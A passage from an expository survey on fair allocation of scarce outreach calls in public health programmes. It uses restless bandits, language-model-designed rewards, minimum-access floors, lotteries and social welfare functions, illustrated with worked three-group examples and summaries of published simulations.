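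Suppose two of the ten patients in group A and eight of the ten in group B are older, and a health worker asks for older patients to get priority. If the reward gives their engaged weeks triple weight, a call is worth 1.2 for an older patient in A, 0.6 for an older patient in B and 0.4 for a younger patient in A, so the ten calls go to the ten older patients. Group A's calls drop from ten to two, and the expected number of engaged patients falls from 19 to 17.4. If most of A's patients spoke one language and most of B's another, the first language group would lose most of its calls because of a request about age.

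In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) ran the Decision-Language Model on ARMMAN data and found that a request to favour low-income mothers raised engagement among them but reduced it among highly educated mothers. The person making the request would probably not have known about the reduction.

Reading the code may not reveal such problems, or even simpler ones. In one published example, the request is to focus on young mothers, but the code rewards characteristic number 7, which in the accompanying list is schooling to between sixth and ninth grade. This may be a numbering error, but a health worker would struggle to notice it in the code.

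### Choosing among candidate rewards

When a request names two groups, a reward can help one much more than the other. Verma and colleagues found that the language model chose unpredictably among candidate rewards in such cases. It sometimes picked a reward that harmed one group when another candidate would have been better for both.

Their solution is to let the language model write the candidates but not choose among them. It writes 20, and a separate program scores each one on each part of the request, usually by simulation. A *social welfare function*, a rule for combining several parties' interests into one score, then selects the winner. The user chooses the rule. For three invented candidates, with 1 meaning no change from the standard policy, the scores might be:

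| Candidate | Older mothers | Low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | **2.40** | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 2.38 | **1.42** | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.34 | 1.37 | **1.17** |

The utilitarian rule picks candidate 1, which has the highest sum of scores but does nothing for low-income mothers. The Nash rule picks candidate 2, which has the highest product. The egalitarian rule picks candidate 3, because its lower score is higher than the lower score of any other candidate.

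The scores are estimates, so the chosen candidate may not be the best one. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can be. If every estimate lies between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, the chosen candidate's combined score is below the best candidate's by at most a fraction 1 − α², or 19% when α = 0.9. The proof requires positive scores, but the simulation-based scores are percentage changes, which can be negative. The proof also covers only the candidates the language model wrote.

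The researchers tested the method on simulated groups of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They took the mothers' behaviour without calls from ARMMAN's records, but those contained too few calls to estimate reliably how much a call helps, so they generated these effects artificially. For requests that named two groups, the Decision-Language Model raised the groups' engagement by a combined 6.2%, while the less favoured group lost 5.3%. The utilitarian rule raised combined engagement by 21.5%, and the less favoured group gained 2.2%. The egalitarian rule raised combined engagement by 11.5%, and the less favoured group gained 2.1%, so on average its combined gain was much smaller than the utilitarian rule's without a larger gain for the less favoured group.

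These results depend heavily on who counts as "older" or "low-income". They cover only the most extreme band of each characteristic, such as the lowest income bracket. Across the three most extreme bands, the utilitarian rule reduced the groups' engagement by a combined 3.4%, and the egalitarian rule by 0.4%. A request to help low-income mothers could therefore cause a mother in the second-lowest income bracket to lose calls.

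The method can also make protecting unmentioned groups a goal. In the table, a shift of 0 would mean that engagement is distributed across unmentioned characteristics the same way as under the standard policy.

| Method | Engagement of favoured groups | Shift across unmentioned characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model chooses, with a request to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
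| Utilitarian rule chooses | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Utilitarian rule chooses, with avoiding shifts as a goal | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid shifts barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. Scoring the shifts and using those scores to help choose among candidate rewards cut the shifts by about two thirds. Surprisingly, the favoured groups also did slightly better, possibly because the scores for favouring them were noisy and the extra goal happened to rule out some poor candidates.

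Favouring a group also lowered total engagement, by 6.2% when the language model chose and by 5.4% under the utilitarian rule. Adding total engagement as a goal reduced the loss to 3.9%.

Repeated simulation for every request is expensive, and a nonprofit with sensitive data may be unable to use a large commercial model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, instead trained an open model on pairs of candidate rewards, using another language model's judgement of which better fitted a request. Such judgements are unreliable because the quality of a reward depends on the policy it produces. The training method therefore treats each judgement as a probability, q, that the first reward is better, and assumes that q could be wrong by up to

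√(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ = 0.04, the allowance is 0.10 for a toss-up and 0.04 when q is 0.95, so the model learns not to be confident about close calls. Kim and colleagues report rewards about as good as those of the Decision-Language Model, at a much lower running cost. The correction helps with uncertain judgements, but it gives little protection if the judging model confidently misreads the request.

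Language models can also help estimate who benefits from treatment. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes healthcare research in which a language model extracts patient characteristics and a second model uses them to predict treatment effects. A bandit algorithm then uses these predictions as its initial rewards.

### Adding a preference to the original objective

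A reward that counts most people's engaged weeks at 0.1 largely abandons the programme's original aim. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, keep the original reward and have a language model add a bonus or penalty for calling people with certain characteristics. The aim is to maximise

λ × U − (1 − λ) × C

where U is the total original reward and C measures how far the distribution of calls is from the one the health worker wants. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The health worker doesn't have to set it. After each simulation, the language model receives a written comparison with the previous round, such as "reward decreased slightly, but coverage improved", and proposes new bonuses.

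A bonus for calling someone raises their Whittle index by exactly the amount of the bonus, whether or not the call helps. In the three-group example, a bonus of more than 0.2 for calls to B would move all ten calls to B, and a bonus of more than 0.4 for calls to C would move them all to C, where they achieve nothing. Multiplying the reward for C's engaged weeks would not move any calls to C, because calling C produces no gain to multiply.

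Xiong and Tambe prove that the process settles on a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning no other policy does better on one of the two aims without doing worse on the other. The proof assumes that the planner always finds the best policy for a given reward, which is unrealistic for large restless bandits. It also assumes that the written feedback points in the right direction on average, with limited error. This is a strong assumption, because misleading feedback is the main way the process could fail. Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak, because a policy that ignores the health worker's preference can also be Pareto-optimal.

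In the simulation, 400 of 800 mothers get a call each week, and half of the mothers have low incomes. The original reward gave low-income mothers 22% of the calls. After a request to "slightly prefer" them, their share rose to 75%. Over five rounds, VORTEX's total reward was more stable than the Decision-Language Model's, and its coverage of the favoured group rose more steadily.

In one published run, the target was for older mothers to get 50% of the calls. Their share rose from 47.6% to 53.3% in the first round, while the total reward fell by only 0.7%. The feedback described this as a success but still included a recommendation for a larger bonus "to reach 50%". The language model sensibly proposed the same bonuses again, but the mistaken recommendation casts doubt on the assumption that the feedback can be trusted.

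The simulation's setup also keeps the loss in overall engagement small when calls are redirected to low-income mothers. A call increases next week's chance of engagement at least as much for them as for otherwise similar high-income mothers. Low-income mothers rank lower because, without further calls, being engaged now makes less difference to whether they are engaged later. The loss could be larger in a programme where the group given priority responded less to calls. The simulation also assumes unusually high capacity, with half of all mothers getting a call each week. In one set of ARMMAN data, staff could call 71 of 2,127 eligible mothers a week, or about 3%.

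### Learning the reward from experts' choices

Experts may find it easier to say who should get a call than to describe their priorities. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from such choices and looks for the reward that would best explain them:

choose R to maximise the sum of log P(each decision | everyone's state, R)

*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to programmes with thousands of people. The algorithm starts with a guess at each person's reward, calculates the Whittle indices, and converts them into probabilities of getting a call. It then adjusts the rewards to make the experts' decisions more likely, and repeats the process.

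No expert can decide individually about thousands of mothers every week, so a manager reviews ten weeks of past calls and gives a general instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers. In this example, a mother's risk score is one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. The software rewrites the past records to follow the instruction, choosing at random among the mothers who qualify, and learns the rewards from the rewritten records. The manager then sees a simulation of the new policy and can approve it or give another instruction.

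Jain and colleagues compared the learned rewards with a simple handwritten version. The handwritten version kept the usual reward of 1 or 0 for high-risk mothers but gave low-risk mothers 0.3 whether or not they were engaged, so calling them could not increase the reward. In 60 simulations, this version left 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, because the policy still concentrated on those for whom calls added most. The learned rewards left only seven without a chance. Much of this improvement probably came from the rewritten records, which spread calls at random among high-risk mothers, a pattern that the algorithm learned rewards to imitate.

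Access to calls changed much more than listening did. Under one instruction, mothers who didn't own their phones got 54% more calls but listened only 1% more. Another moved calls to mothers for whom a call made the most difference, and they got 260% more calls and listened 11% more.

The learned policy can also depart from the instruction. In a version that tracked the last three weeks, the manager asked for fewer calls to several kinds of mothers, including those who had listened for two weeks and then missed one, but these mothers got more calls. Jain and colleagues think this happened because another missed week would have put them in a state the manager wanted to avoid.

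If the algorithm learned directly from staff's past choices, it could copy their biases. Suppose a call would raise the chance of engagement by 0.5 in B and 0.4 in A, but staff wrongly believe that B's patients don't respond, and call only A. An algorithm given the true effects can fit these choices only by assigning an engaged week in B at most 0.8 times the value of one in A. Staff's mistake about whether calls work would then be built into the algorithm as a lower value on the health of B's patients, and B would still get no calls even after staff learned the truth.

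Very different values can also lead to the same choices. With the original gains of 0.4 and 0.2, calling only A is consistent with giving B's engaged weeks any weight from 0 to 2. We therefore can't tell from the records whether staff care nothing about B or care almost twice as much about B as about A.

In the American care-management programme described earlier, doctors' enrolment decisions corrected little of the score's racial bias, so a reward learned from those decisions would probably have preserved much of it. Rewriting the records gives a manager a chance to correct such a pattern, but only if they notice it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a manager may give a wrong instruction, and rely on the simulation to show the consequences before anyone approves the new policy. The manager sees summaries by characteristics such as income, education, language and phone ownership, so they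 could still miss a harmful shift related to a characteristic not included in the summaries.

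## Guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of support

Changing the reward changes who ranks first, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a call. In the ARMMAN simulations, a handwritten reward meant to favour high-risk mothers still left most of them with no chance of a call. A programme can instead keep its reward and have the algorithm maximise total benefit only among policies that give everyone some access.

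### A lottery and a floor in the three-group example

The simplest such rule is a lottery. Each week, the programme draws ten of the 30 patients at random, so everyone has a one in three chance of a call. Each group gets 3.3 calls on average, and 6.33 + 2.67 + 8 = 17 patients engage. That is halfway between the 15 who engage without any calls and the 19 who engage when A gets all ten calls.

A *floor* guarantees everyone a minimum chance of support, ℓ, and lets the algorithm allocate the remaining calls. With a floor of 0.2, the guarantee uses 30 × 0.2 = 6 calls, two for each group. The other four go to A, where they increase engagement most, so A gets six calls and B and C get two each. In total, 7.4 + 2.4 + 8 = 17.8 patients engage. For any floor up to one third, the number engaged is 19 − 6ℓ.

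Each patient in B can now expect about ten calls a year instead of none, but their chance of being engaged in a given week rises only from 0.2 to 0.24. Most of the overall loss in engagement comes from giving calls to C. Moving two calls from A to B means 0.4 fewer engaged patients, while moving two to C means 0.8 fewer and helps nobody.

| Rule | Calls to A, B, C | Patients engaged | Chance of being engaged in B |
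|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise benefit | 10, 0, 0 | 19.0 | 0.20 |
| Floor of 0.2 for everyone | 6, 2, 2 | 17.8 | 0.24 |
| Floor of 0.2 for A and B only | 8, 2, 0 | 18.6 | 0.24 |
| Lottery for everyone | 3.3 each | 17.0 | 0.267 |
| Lottery for A and B only | 5, 5, 0 | 18.0 | 0.30 |

A lottery that leaves out C does better than the universal floor, both for B and in total. In this example, who is eligible matters more than whether the programme uses a lottery or a floor. But to leave out C, the programme has to know that calls don't help C's patients, and it may have little evidence about that when it starts.

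### A guaranteed turn

A weekly chance of 0.2 means a call every five weeks on average, but some patients will be unlucky. About 11% of those at the floor would get no call in ten weeks, which matters if the programme lasts only ten weeks. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, guarantee actual turns instead:

number of turns for each person in every L rounds ≥ η

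Guaranteeing each of N people at least η turns in every L rounds takes N × η of the k × L turns available, where k is the number of people the programme can help per round. In one simulation, 100 people shared ten turns per round and each had to get at least two turns in every 50 rounds, so the guarantee used 200 of every 500 turns.

Li and Varakantham's algorithm first gives a place to anyone whose guarantee would otherwise be broken in that round, then fills the remaining places by Whittle index as usual. They prove that waiting until the last moment to meet a person's guarantee is optimal under certain conditions on that person's transition probabilities, which ensure that help has a greater effect the longer the person has gone without it.

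However, too many guaranteed calls can fall due at once. Suppose the three-group programme guarantees everyone a call every five weeks but leaves those calls until the last possible week. Group A gets all ten weekly calls for the first four weeks. In the fifth week, all 20 patients in B and C are due a call, and staff can make only ten. The programme should have started the guaranteed calls earlier, but how much earlier depends on how many other people are waiting.

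Guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of support undermines the main advantage of the Whittle index, which is that each person's score depends on that person alone. Herlihy and colleagues considered raising the score of anyone who is overdue. That works for one person, but when many people are overdue, all their scores rise and the ranking no longer shows who should go first. Leaving the index unchanged can deny some people support entirely. They simulated 1,000 pairs of people competing for one turn per round over 365 rounds. In 515 pairs, one person's index was higher whatever state the two were in, so the other could never get a turn.

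### ProbFair: a chance between two bounds

Herlihy and colleagues therefore gave up deadlines and guaranteed a probability. Their algorithm, ProbFair, assigns each person i a fixed chance pᵢ of support in every round. It chooses these chances to

maximise f₁(p₁) + f₂(p₂) + … + f_N(p_N)

subject to ℓ ≤ pᵢ ≤ u for everyone, and p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = k

Here u is a ceiling on anyone's chance. The floor cannot exceed k/N, which is one third in the three-group example, and the ceiling cannot be lower than that. The function f(p) is the share of time a person spends engaged in the long run if they get support with probability p:

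f(p) = r(p) ÷ (r(p) + d(p))

where r(p) is the chance that the person returns next round if not engaged, and d(p) is the chance that they drop out if engaged. Both are averages over rounds with and without support.

Participant A from the first section has a 0.1 chance of returning without a call and a 0.4 chance with one, and a 0.1 chance of dropping out either way. Participant A is therefore engaged 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50% of the time without calls and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80% of the time with a call every week. A one in five chance of a call each week raises engagement from 50% to 0.16 ÷ 0.26 = 62%. The curve of engagement against the chance of a call is concave, meaning that the first calls do the most good. If calls mainly stop a person from dropping out, the curve can be convex, meaning that each additional call does more good than the one before.

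ProbFair finds the probabilities and uses them as follows:

1. It separates people with concave curves from people with convex ones.
2. It tries many ways of dividing the k turns between these two sets.
3. In the concave set, it shifts probability between people until no shift raises the total. In the convex set, concentrating support pays, so it gives the ceiling to those with the largest f(u) − f(ℓ) and the floor to the others, with at most one person in between.
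4. It keeps the division with the highest total.
5. In each round, it draws exactly k people in such a way that each person's chance of selection is pᵢ.

If the last step of the three-group programme were a separate random draw for each patient, the programme would make ten calls on average but often eight or twelve. A rounding procedure avoids this by adjusting the probabilities in pairs. For instance, two patients' chances of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.8 and 0 three times out of four, and 0 and 0.8 otherwise. The total stays at 0.8, and each patient's chance stays the same on average. The procedure continues until every probability is 0 or 1.

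When curves are concave, a floor may not reduce total engagement. If participants A and B from the first section share one call a week, ProbFair maximizes their combined engagement by giving A a 0.8 chance of the call and B a 0.2 chance, so a floor of 0.2 changes nothing. Even splitting the calls equally lowers their combined engagement by only about 1%. In the three-group example, by contrast, every call to a group adds the same amount, so any floor reduces the total.

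ProbFair ignores people's current states when it draws, so it may call participant A in a week when A is already listening and a call makes no difference. Herlihy and colleagues measured the resulting loss of benefit by removing the floor, and ProbFair still achieved 97% of the benefit of the Whittle index. Over their simulation's 180 rounds, an equal split would have given everyone 36 turns.

They compared ProbFair, with a floor on each person's chance of support, to several methods that guarantee turns. The best of these methods placed the guaranteed turns at random times within each interval and assigned the remaining turns by the Whittle index. In the table, benefit is a percentage of what the Whittle index achieves. Unevenness is 0 if everyone gets the same number of turns and 100 under the Whittle index.

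| Rule | Minimum turns per person | Benefit | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbFair, ℓ = 0.056 | 10 on average | 88.7% | 82 |
| Guaranteed turns at random times | 10 | 90.8% | 74 |
| ProbFair, ℓ = 0.1 | 18 on average | 80.8% | 60 |
| Guaranteed turns at random times | 18 | 81.5% | 53 |
| Taking turns in a fixed order | 36 | 57.0% | 0 |
| Lottery | none | 50.0% | 10 |

Reserving half of all turns for the guarantee, as ℓ = 0.1 does, therefore reduced the benefit by about a fifth. The simpler rule achieved slightly more benefit than ProbFair and spread turns more evenly. ProbFair's advantage is that its probabilities are proven to be close to the best possible for a policy that ignores current states, while the simpler rule has no such proof.

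*Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (Zamir and Hou, 2026) restores a separate score for each person by adding a second penalty to the one behind the Whittle index. The first penalty, λ, reflects the limited number of turns. The second, μ, applies to each round in which a person goes without support. For every λ, the algorithm finds the μ that best enforces the person's minimum share of turns. The person's score is the highest λ at which support is still worthwhile.

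Zamir and Hou prove that this policy approaches the best possible reward and meets every guarantee as the numbers of people and turns grow together. This is consistent with what Herlihy and colleagues found, because the new guarantee covers a long-run average and sets no deadline. Zamir and Hou designed and tested the method for wireless networks, so its performance in a health programme is unknown.

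### Chances that rise with benefit

A universal floor treats patients in C, who gain nothing, the same as patients in B. Other rules link a person's chance to how much they would gain. Under Li and Varakantham's "soft fairness" rule, a policy must never favour one person over another if helping the other would bring more long-term reward. Their algorithm, SoftFair, estimates each person's long-term gain from support, λᵢ, and draws people one at a time with chances proportional to

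exp(c × λᵢ)

When c is close to 0, this is a lottery, and as c grows, it approaches a strict ranking by benefit. With c = 3, group A in the three-group example would get about five calls, B three and C two, and 17.6 patients would engage.

Li and Varakantham tested SoftFair in a simulation of 100 patients with sleep apnoea, who need to wear a breathing mask every night. With ten turns per round, SoftFair achieved 93% of the benefit of the best policy that ignores fairness, and choosing at random achieved 79%. In the simulation by Herlihy and colleagues, random choice achieved only 50%. Li and Varakantham explain that the patients in their data behaved similarly, so it mattered less who got support. Fairness reduces the total benefit only a little in such a population, so a programme should find out how much its own participants differ before relying on the results of either simulation.

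The soft fairness rule guarantees little. It allows people with a small gain to have almost no chance of support. Even a strict ranking by benefit satisfies it, because such a ranking never favours anyone with a smaller gain. The rule also forbids giving patients in B a better chance than patients in A, so it rules out putting the worst-off first whenever they gain less.

Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, make each person's chance proportional to "merit". They base merit on μ, the share of time a person would be engaged if they always got support minus the share if they never did. With one turn per round, the rule is

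chance of support = g(μᵢ) ÷ (sum of g(μⱼ) over everyone)

where g converts the gain into a positive number. If merit could be the gain itself, A would get 6.7 calls, B 3.3 and C none. B would do as well as under the lottery, and 18.3 patients would engage instead of 17.0. But the method requires everyone's merit to be above zero. Sood and colleagues used exp(3μ) in their experiments, which in this example gives the same result as SoftFair with c = 3.

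A programme that helps several people at once cannot always give patients chances of support exactly proportional to their merit. With ten calls, a patient with more than a tenth of the total merit would need a chance above 100%. "Merit" is also a questionable name for a quantity that depends partly on patients' circumstances.

### Keeping a guarantee while still learning

ProbFair needs to know everyone's transition probabilities in advance. Wang, Xiong and Li (2024), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, developed an algorithm, Fair-UCRL, that learns them while the programme runs. Each person n must get support in at least a share ηₙ of rounds in the long run. The algorithm works in blocks of rounds, and in each block it

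1. estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the records so far, with a margin of error that shrinks as records accumulate;
2. assumes the most favourable values within those margins, which encourages it to try options with few records;
3. calculates how often each person should get support in each state, treating the budget and the guarantees as averages;
4. uses these frequencies as scores and, in every round of the block, helps the people with the highest scores.

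Because the algorithm starts without the probabilities, it cannot meet every guarantee from the first round. Wang and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of *regret*, or shortfall, after T rounds:

reward regret = T × (average reward of the best fair policy) − expected reward so far

fairness regret for person n = T × ηₙ − expected number of turns so far

Someone with a guaranteed share of 0.2 is owed 20 turns after 100 rounds. If they can expect only 14, their fairness regret is 6. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both kinds of regret grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. If the shortfall grew at that rate, it would double to 12 turns after 400 rounds, when the person is owed 80. The average shortfall per round would halve, from 0.06 to 0.03.

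That is reassuring only for programmes with very many rounds. In one simulation, a guarantee could still be unmet after about 6,500 rounds, or 125 years of weekly calls. A variant of the algorithm avoids this by giving all the guaranteed turns at the start of each block and optimising only the remaining turns. A health programme that has promised its participants a minimum should probably use the variant, even if the variant learns less efficiently. Another limitation is that the model counts reward only from people who get support in that round, whereas a health programme also values engagement among people it did not call.

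### The case for randomising

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) use the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness to defend allocating by chance, which some people will consider a poor way to decide who gets medical help. On this theory, a person has a *claim* to a good if they are owed it as a matter of fairness, for example because they need it. People with stronger claims deserve a better chance, but their claims do not cancel weaker ones. When there isn't enough for everybody, a weighted lottery gives each claimant a chance of receiving the good, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim. In a weekly programme, repeated chances also turn into actual calls.

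The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a treatment and another a 1% chance, it would be wrong to let the second get the treatment by luck. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

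They also argue for a partial lottery because predictions are uncertain. A strict ranking treats small differences between predictions as if they were real, and repeats the same mistakes on the same people. They tested the lottery on records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, with places for a quarter of them. When all the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63% of those chosen did stay out of work for at least a year. Giving half the places to those at the highest risk and allocating the other half by lottery lowered this share by only 0.8 percentage points. Such a small loss of accuracy seems justified, although the test measured whether places went to people at risk, not whether the help would have worked.

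Choosing at random among equally accurate models spreads support less effectively. Ten places can be given to 25 equally qualified people in over 3.2 million ways (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Allocation Multiplicity*), but in a healthcare case study, the models the researchers trained produced only a narrow range of the possible selections. If the data make some qualified people look unsuitable, every accurate model may reject them, and choosing a model at random won't help.

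A partial lottery can also be arbitrary near its cutoffs, where a tiny change in score moves someone from no chance of support to a real one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a "clipped linear lottery", in which the chance changes gradually with the score. For programmes that already use a lottery, *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) suggests raising the chances of people with better expected outcomes, but penalising large departures from the existing chances. This keeps the procedure that participants already accept.

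### What the programme learns from a floor

A guaranteed chance also produces evidence. To make a study's results easier to analyse, Trella and colleagues limit the algorithm's preferred probability, π, on both sides:

probability used = min(π_max, max(π, π_min))

In the three-group example, a floor of 0.2 gives group B 104 calls a year. If the programme started with 25 records of calls to B, adding a year of these calls would reduce the standard error of B's estimated response from about 0.10 to 0.04. This would help break the feedback loop in which a group that gets no calls can never produce evidence that calls work.

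The upper limit also matters because when A gets all ten calls, the programme never observes A's patients without one and could not detect whether they had stopped needing help. Under the floor, they go without a call in four weeks out of ten. Sood and colleagues similarly found that supporting more people in each round did not always help their algorithm learn a fair policy. Its fairness regret was lowest when about 30% of people got support in each round in two simulations, and about half in a third.

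The calls to C also have some use, since they show how much calls help there. After a year, the programme could estimate the effect of a call with a standard error of about 0.04, or somewhat more because the records come from only ten patients. It would then have good reason to lower C's floor and give those calls to people who benefit.

### Equal access and the worst-off

Giving everyone the same chance can widen the gap between groups. Without calls, A is 0.3 ahead of B, and the lottery widens this lead to 0.37 because a call helps a patient in A twice as much as a patient in B. *Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026) warns of the same effect.

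The floor of 0.2 reduces inequality compared with the benefit-maximising policy. The gap between the highest and lowest groups falls from 0.7 to 0.56, and the Gini index falls from 0.246 to 0.210. But B's improvement accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.14 reduction in the gap, and the rest comes from A's patients doing worse.

Herlihy and colleagues chose equal access partly because equalising outcomes among very different patients could greatly reduce the total benefit. But access is not the right measure of fairness in every programme. Zhao notes that equality of action, opportunity, benefit and outcome each imply a different policy when resources are scarce.

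A programme can also set different minimums for different groups. If patients in B had a minimum chance of 0.5 of getting a call and nobody else had a minimum, A and B would get five calls each, 18 patients would engage, and the chance of a patient in B being engaged would rise to 0.3. The minimum should apply to each patient, so that the group's calls don't all go to the same few people.

*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes work that guarantees a minimum average reward instead of a minimum share of selections. A minimum reward is closer to what patients ultimately need, but it may be impossible to guarantee. For example, the three-group programme can promise everyone any chance of a call up to one third, but it cannot raise B's chance of being engaged above 0.4, even by giving B all ten calls.

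## Optimising for the worst-off group or for balanced outcomes

The three-group programme has to stop maximising the sum of rewards to bring group B's chance of being engaged close to its limit of 0.4. It can instead maximise one of the social welfare functions that can also help choose among candidate rewards. The algorithm then looks for the policy whose group outcomes score highest on that function.

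*Maximin* scores a policy by its lowest group average, so the score improves only when the worst-off group does better. In the example, the maximin policy gives group B all ten calls. B then averages 0.4, A stays at 0.5, and 17 patients engage.

*Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the groups' outcomes. A 10% rise counts the same in any group, so one more engaged patient counts for more in a group with few engaged patients. The split with the highest Nash welfare is four calls for A and six for B. Their averages become 0.66 and 0.32, and 6.6 + 3.2 + 8 = 17.8 patients engage. A floor of 0.2 for everyone gives the same total but leaves B at 0.24, because two calls a week go to C.

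### One family of welfare functions

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, treat the sum, Nash welfare and maximin as members of one family, the power means:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes of the n groups. With p = 1, this is the plain average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum if the groups are equally large. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest outcome.

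| p | Calls to A, B, C | Patients engaged | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 10, 0, 0 | 19.0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 9, 1, 0 | 18.8 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 4, 6, 0 | 17.8 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 1, 9, 0 | 17.2 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| −∞ (maximin) | 0, 10, 0 | 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Half of the calls go to different recipients when p changes from 0.5 to 0. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can lead to very different policies, which makes p hard to choose in the abstract.

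The Gini index is 0.246 when A gets every call, 0.180 under Nash welfare and 0.157 under maximin. Unlike the Gini index, a power mean never improves just because someone does worse, so a programme that maximises one has no reason to withhold calls from A except to give them to someone else.

Nash welfare can also keep the allocation unchanged when records are incomplete. In an earlier variant of the example, the phone logs captured only 45% of B's engaged weeks, and the benefit-maximising policy sent every call to the wrong group. Under Nash welfare, this under-recording multiplies every policy's score by 0.45, so the split stays at four and six calls. This works only when the errors are proportional. The split also depends on what counts as zero. If the programme multiplied the gains from calls instead of the outcomes and left C out of the calculation, A and B would get five calls each.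 With C included, its gain of zero would make every policy's score zero.

Other families of welfare functions treat inequality differently. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) compares power means, which respond to relative differences, with Kolm functions, which respond to absolute differences. Adding 0.1 to everyone's outcome raises a Kolm score by exactly 0.1. A third family, generalised Gini welfare, ranks outcomes from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight.

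The main objection to maximin is that it gives the worst-off absolute priority. Suppose a call raised a B patient's chance of engaging only from 0.2 to 0.21. Maximin would still give B all ten calls, adding one engaged patient every ten weeks, when the same calls to A would add four every week. Nash welfare would give all ten calls to A. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first might still prefer Nash welfare here, because B loses almost nothing.

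### Dividing the budget between groups

In the three-group example, these splits can be worked out by hand. In a real restless bandit, even finding out what one group could achieve with a given number of calls is a hard problem. Killian and colleagues therefore use two steps in their *equitable restless bandits*. An outer step divides the budget between groups, and an inner step chooses people within each group. The outer step aims to

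maximise f(V₁(b₁), V₂(b₂), …) subject to b₁ + b₂ + … = K

Here b₁ is the number of calls per round for the first group, V₁ is the total reward that group can then expect over the programme, and f is the welfare function.

They estimate each V from the Whittle indices. To find out what a group could do with six calls a round, the algorithm sorts its members by index and sets the price of a call halfway between the sixth and seventh highest. It solves each person's small problem at that price, adds up the values, and adds back the price of six calls for every round. The estimate is never too low. Killian and colleagues prove that it rises with each extra call, but by less and less, so the algorithm can hand out calls one at a time:

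1. Start with no calls for any group and estimate each group's outcome.
2. Give one call to the group with the lowest average (for maximin), or to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest proportion (for Nash welfare).
3. Estimate that group's outcome again, and repeat until all K calls are allocated.
4. Within each group, call the people with the highest Whittle indices.

The maximin version is known as *water-filling* because it keeps raising the lowest level. In the three-group example, B is still the lowest after ten calls, so it gets all ten. Under Nash welfare, the first call goes to B because it would raise B's average by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.22, but A's by only 8%, from 0.50 to 0.54. The next two calls also go to B. A fourth call to B would add only 7.7%, so A gets that one, and the groups then alternate until B has six calls and A has four.

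Killian and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true value, but the limit is loose. With 100 people, 20 calls and 20 rounds, the limit is 1,600, while the maximum reward is 2,000. The proof also assumes that everyone behaves identically, so the simulations are better evidence of how well the method works.

### Why Nash welfare favours small groups

The simple version of the Nash algorithm can unintentionally favour smaller groups. Suppose a programme has ten calls a week and 40 patients, all like those in B, with 30 in one group and ten in the other. Without calls, the large group has six engaged patients on average and the small one has two. A call adds 0.2 to either total, a rise of 3.3% for the large group and 10% for the small one. The small group therefore gets all ten calls, so each of its patients gets one every week, while identical patients in the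 large group never get any.

Using group averages instead of totals doesn't help, because dividing by group size changes every policy's product by the same factor. Killian and colleagues correct the bias by making the groups the same size on paper:

1. Draw extra copies of people from each smaller group until all groups are as large as the largest.
2. Run the Nash algorithm on these enlarged groups.
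3. Scale each group's calls back in proportion to its real size.

With both groups enlarged to 30, the ten calls split evenly between them. Scaling the groups back to their original sizes gives 7.5 calls to the large group and 2.5 to the small one, so every patient has a one-in-four chance of a call.

The correction assumes that a group three times as large, with three times as many calls, would achieve about three times as much. This held up well in Killian and colleagues' simulations, though they did not prove it. The assumption seems least safe for very small groups, since copying five people many times still gives information about only five people.

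### What the simulations found

The first simulation was an artificial test with 100 people over 20 rounds. Three of its five groups responded strongly to help and were rarely in the good state without it. The other two were in the good state 40% of the time whether or not they got help. Killian and colleagues also simulated a maternal health phone programme and a diabetes programme. The table compares their equitable policies with the benefit-maximising Whittle index.

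| Simulation | People helped per round | Inequality (Gini index) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
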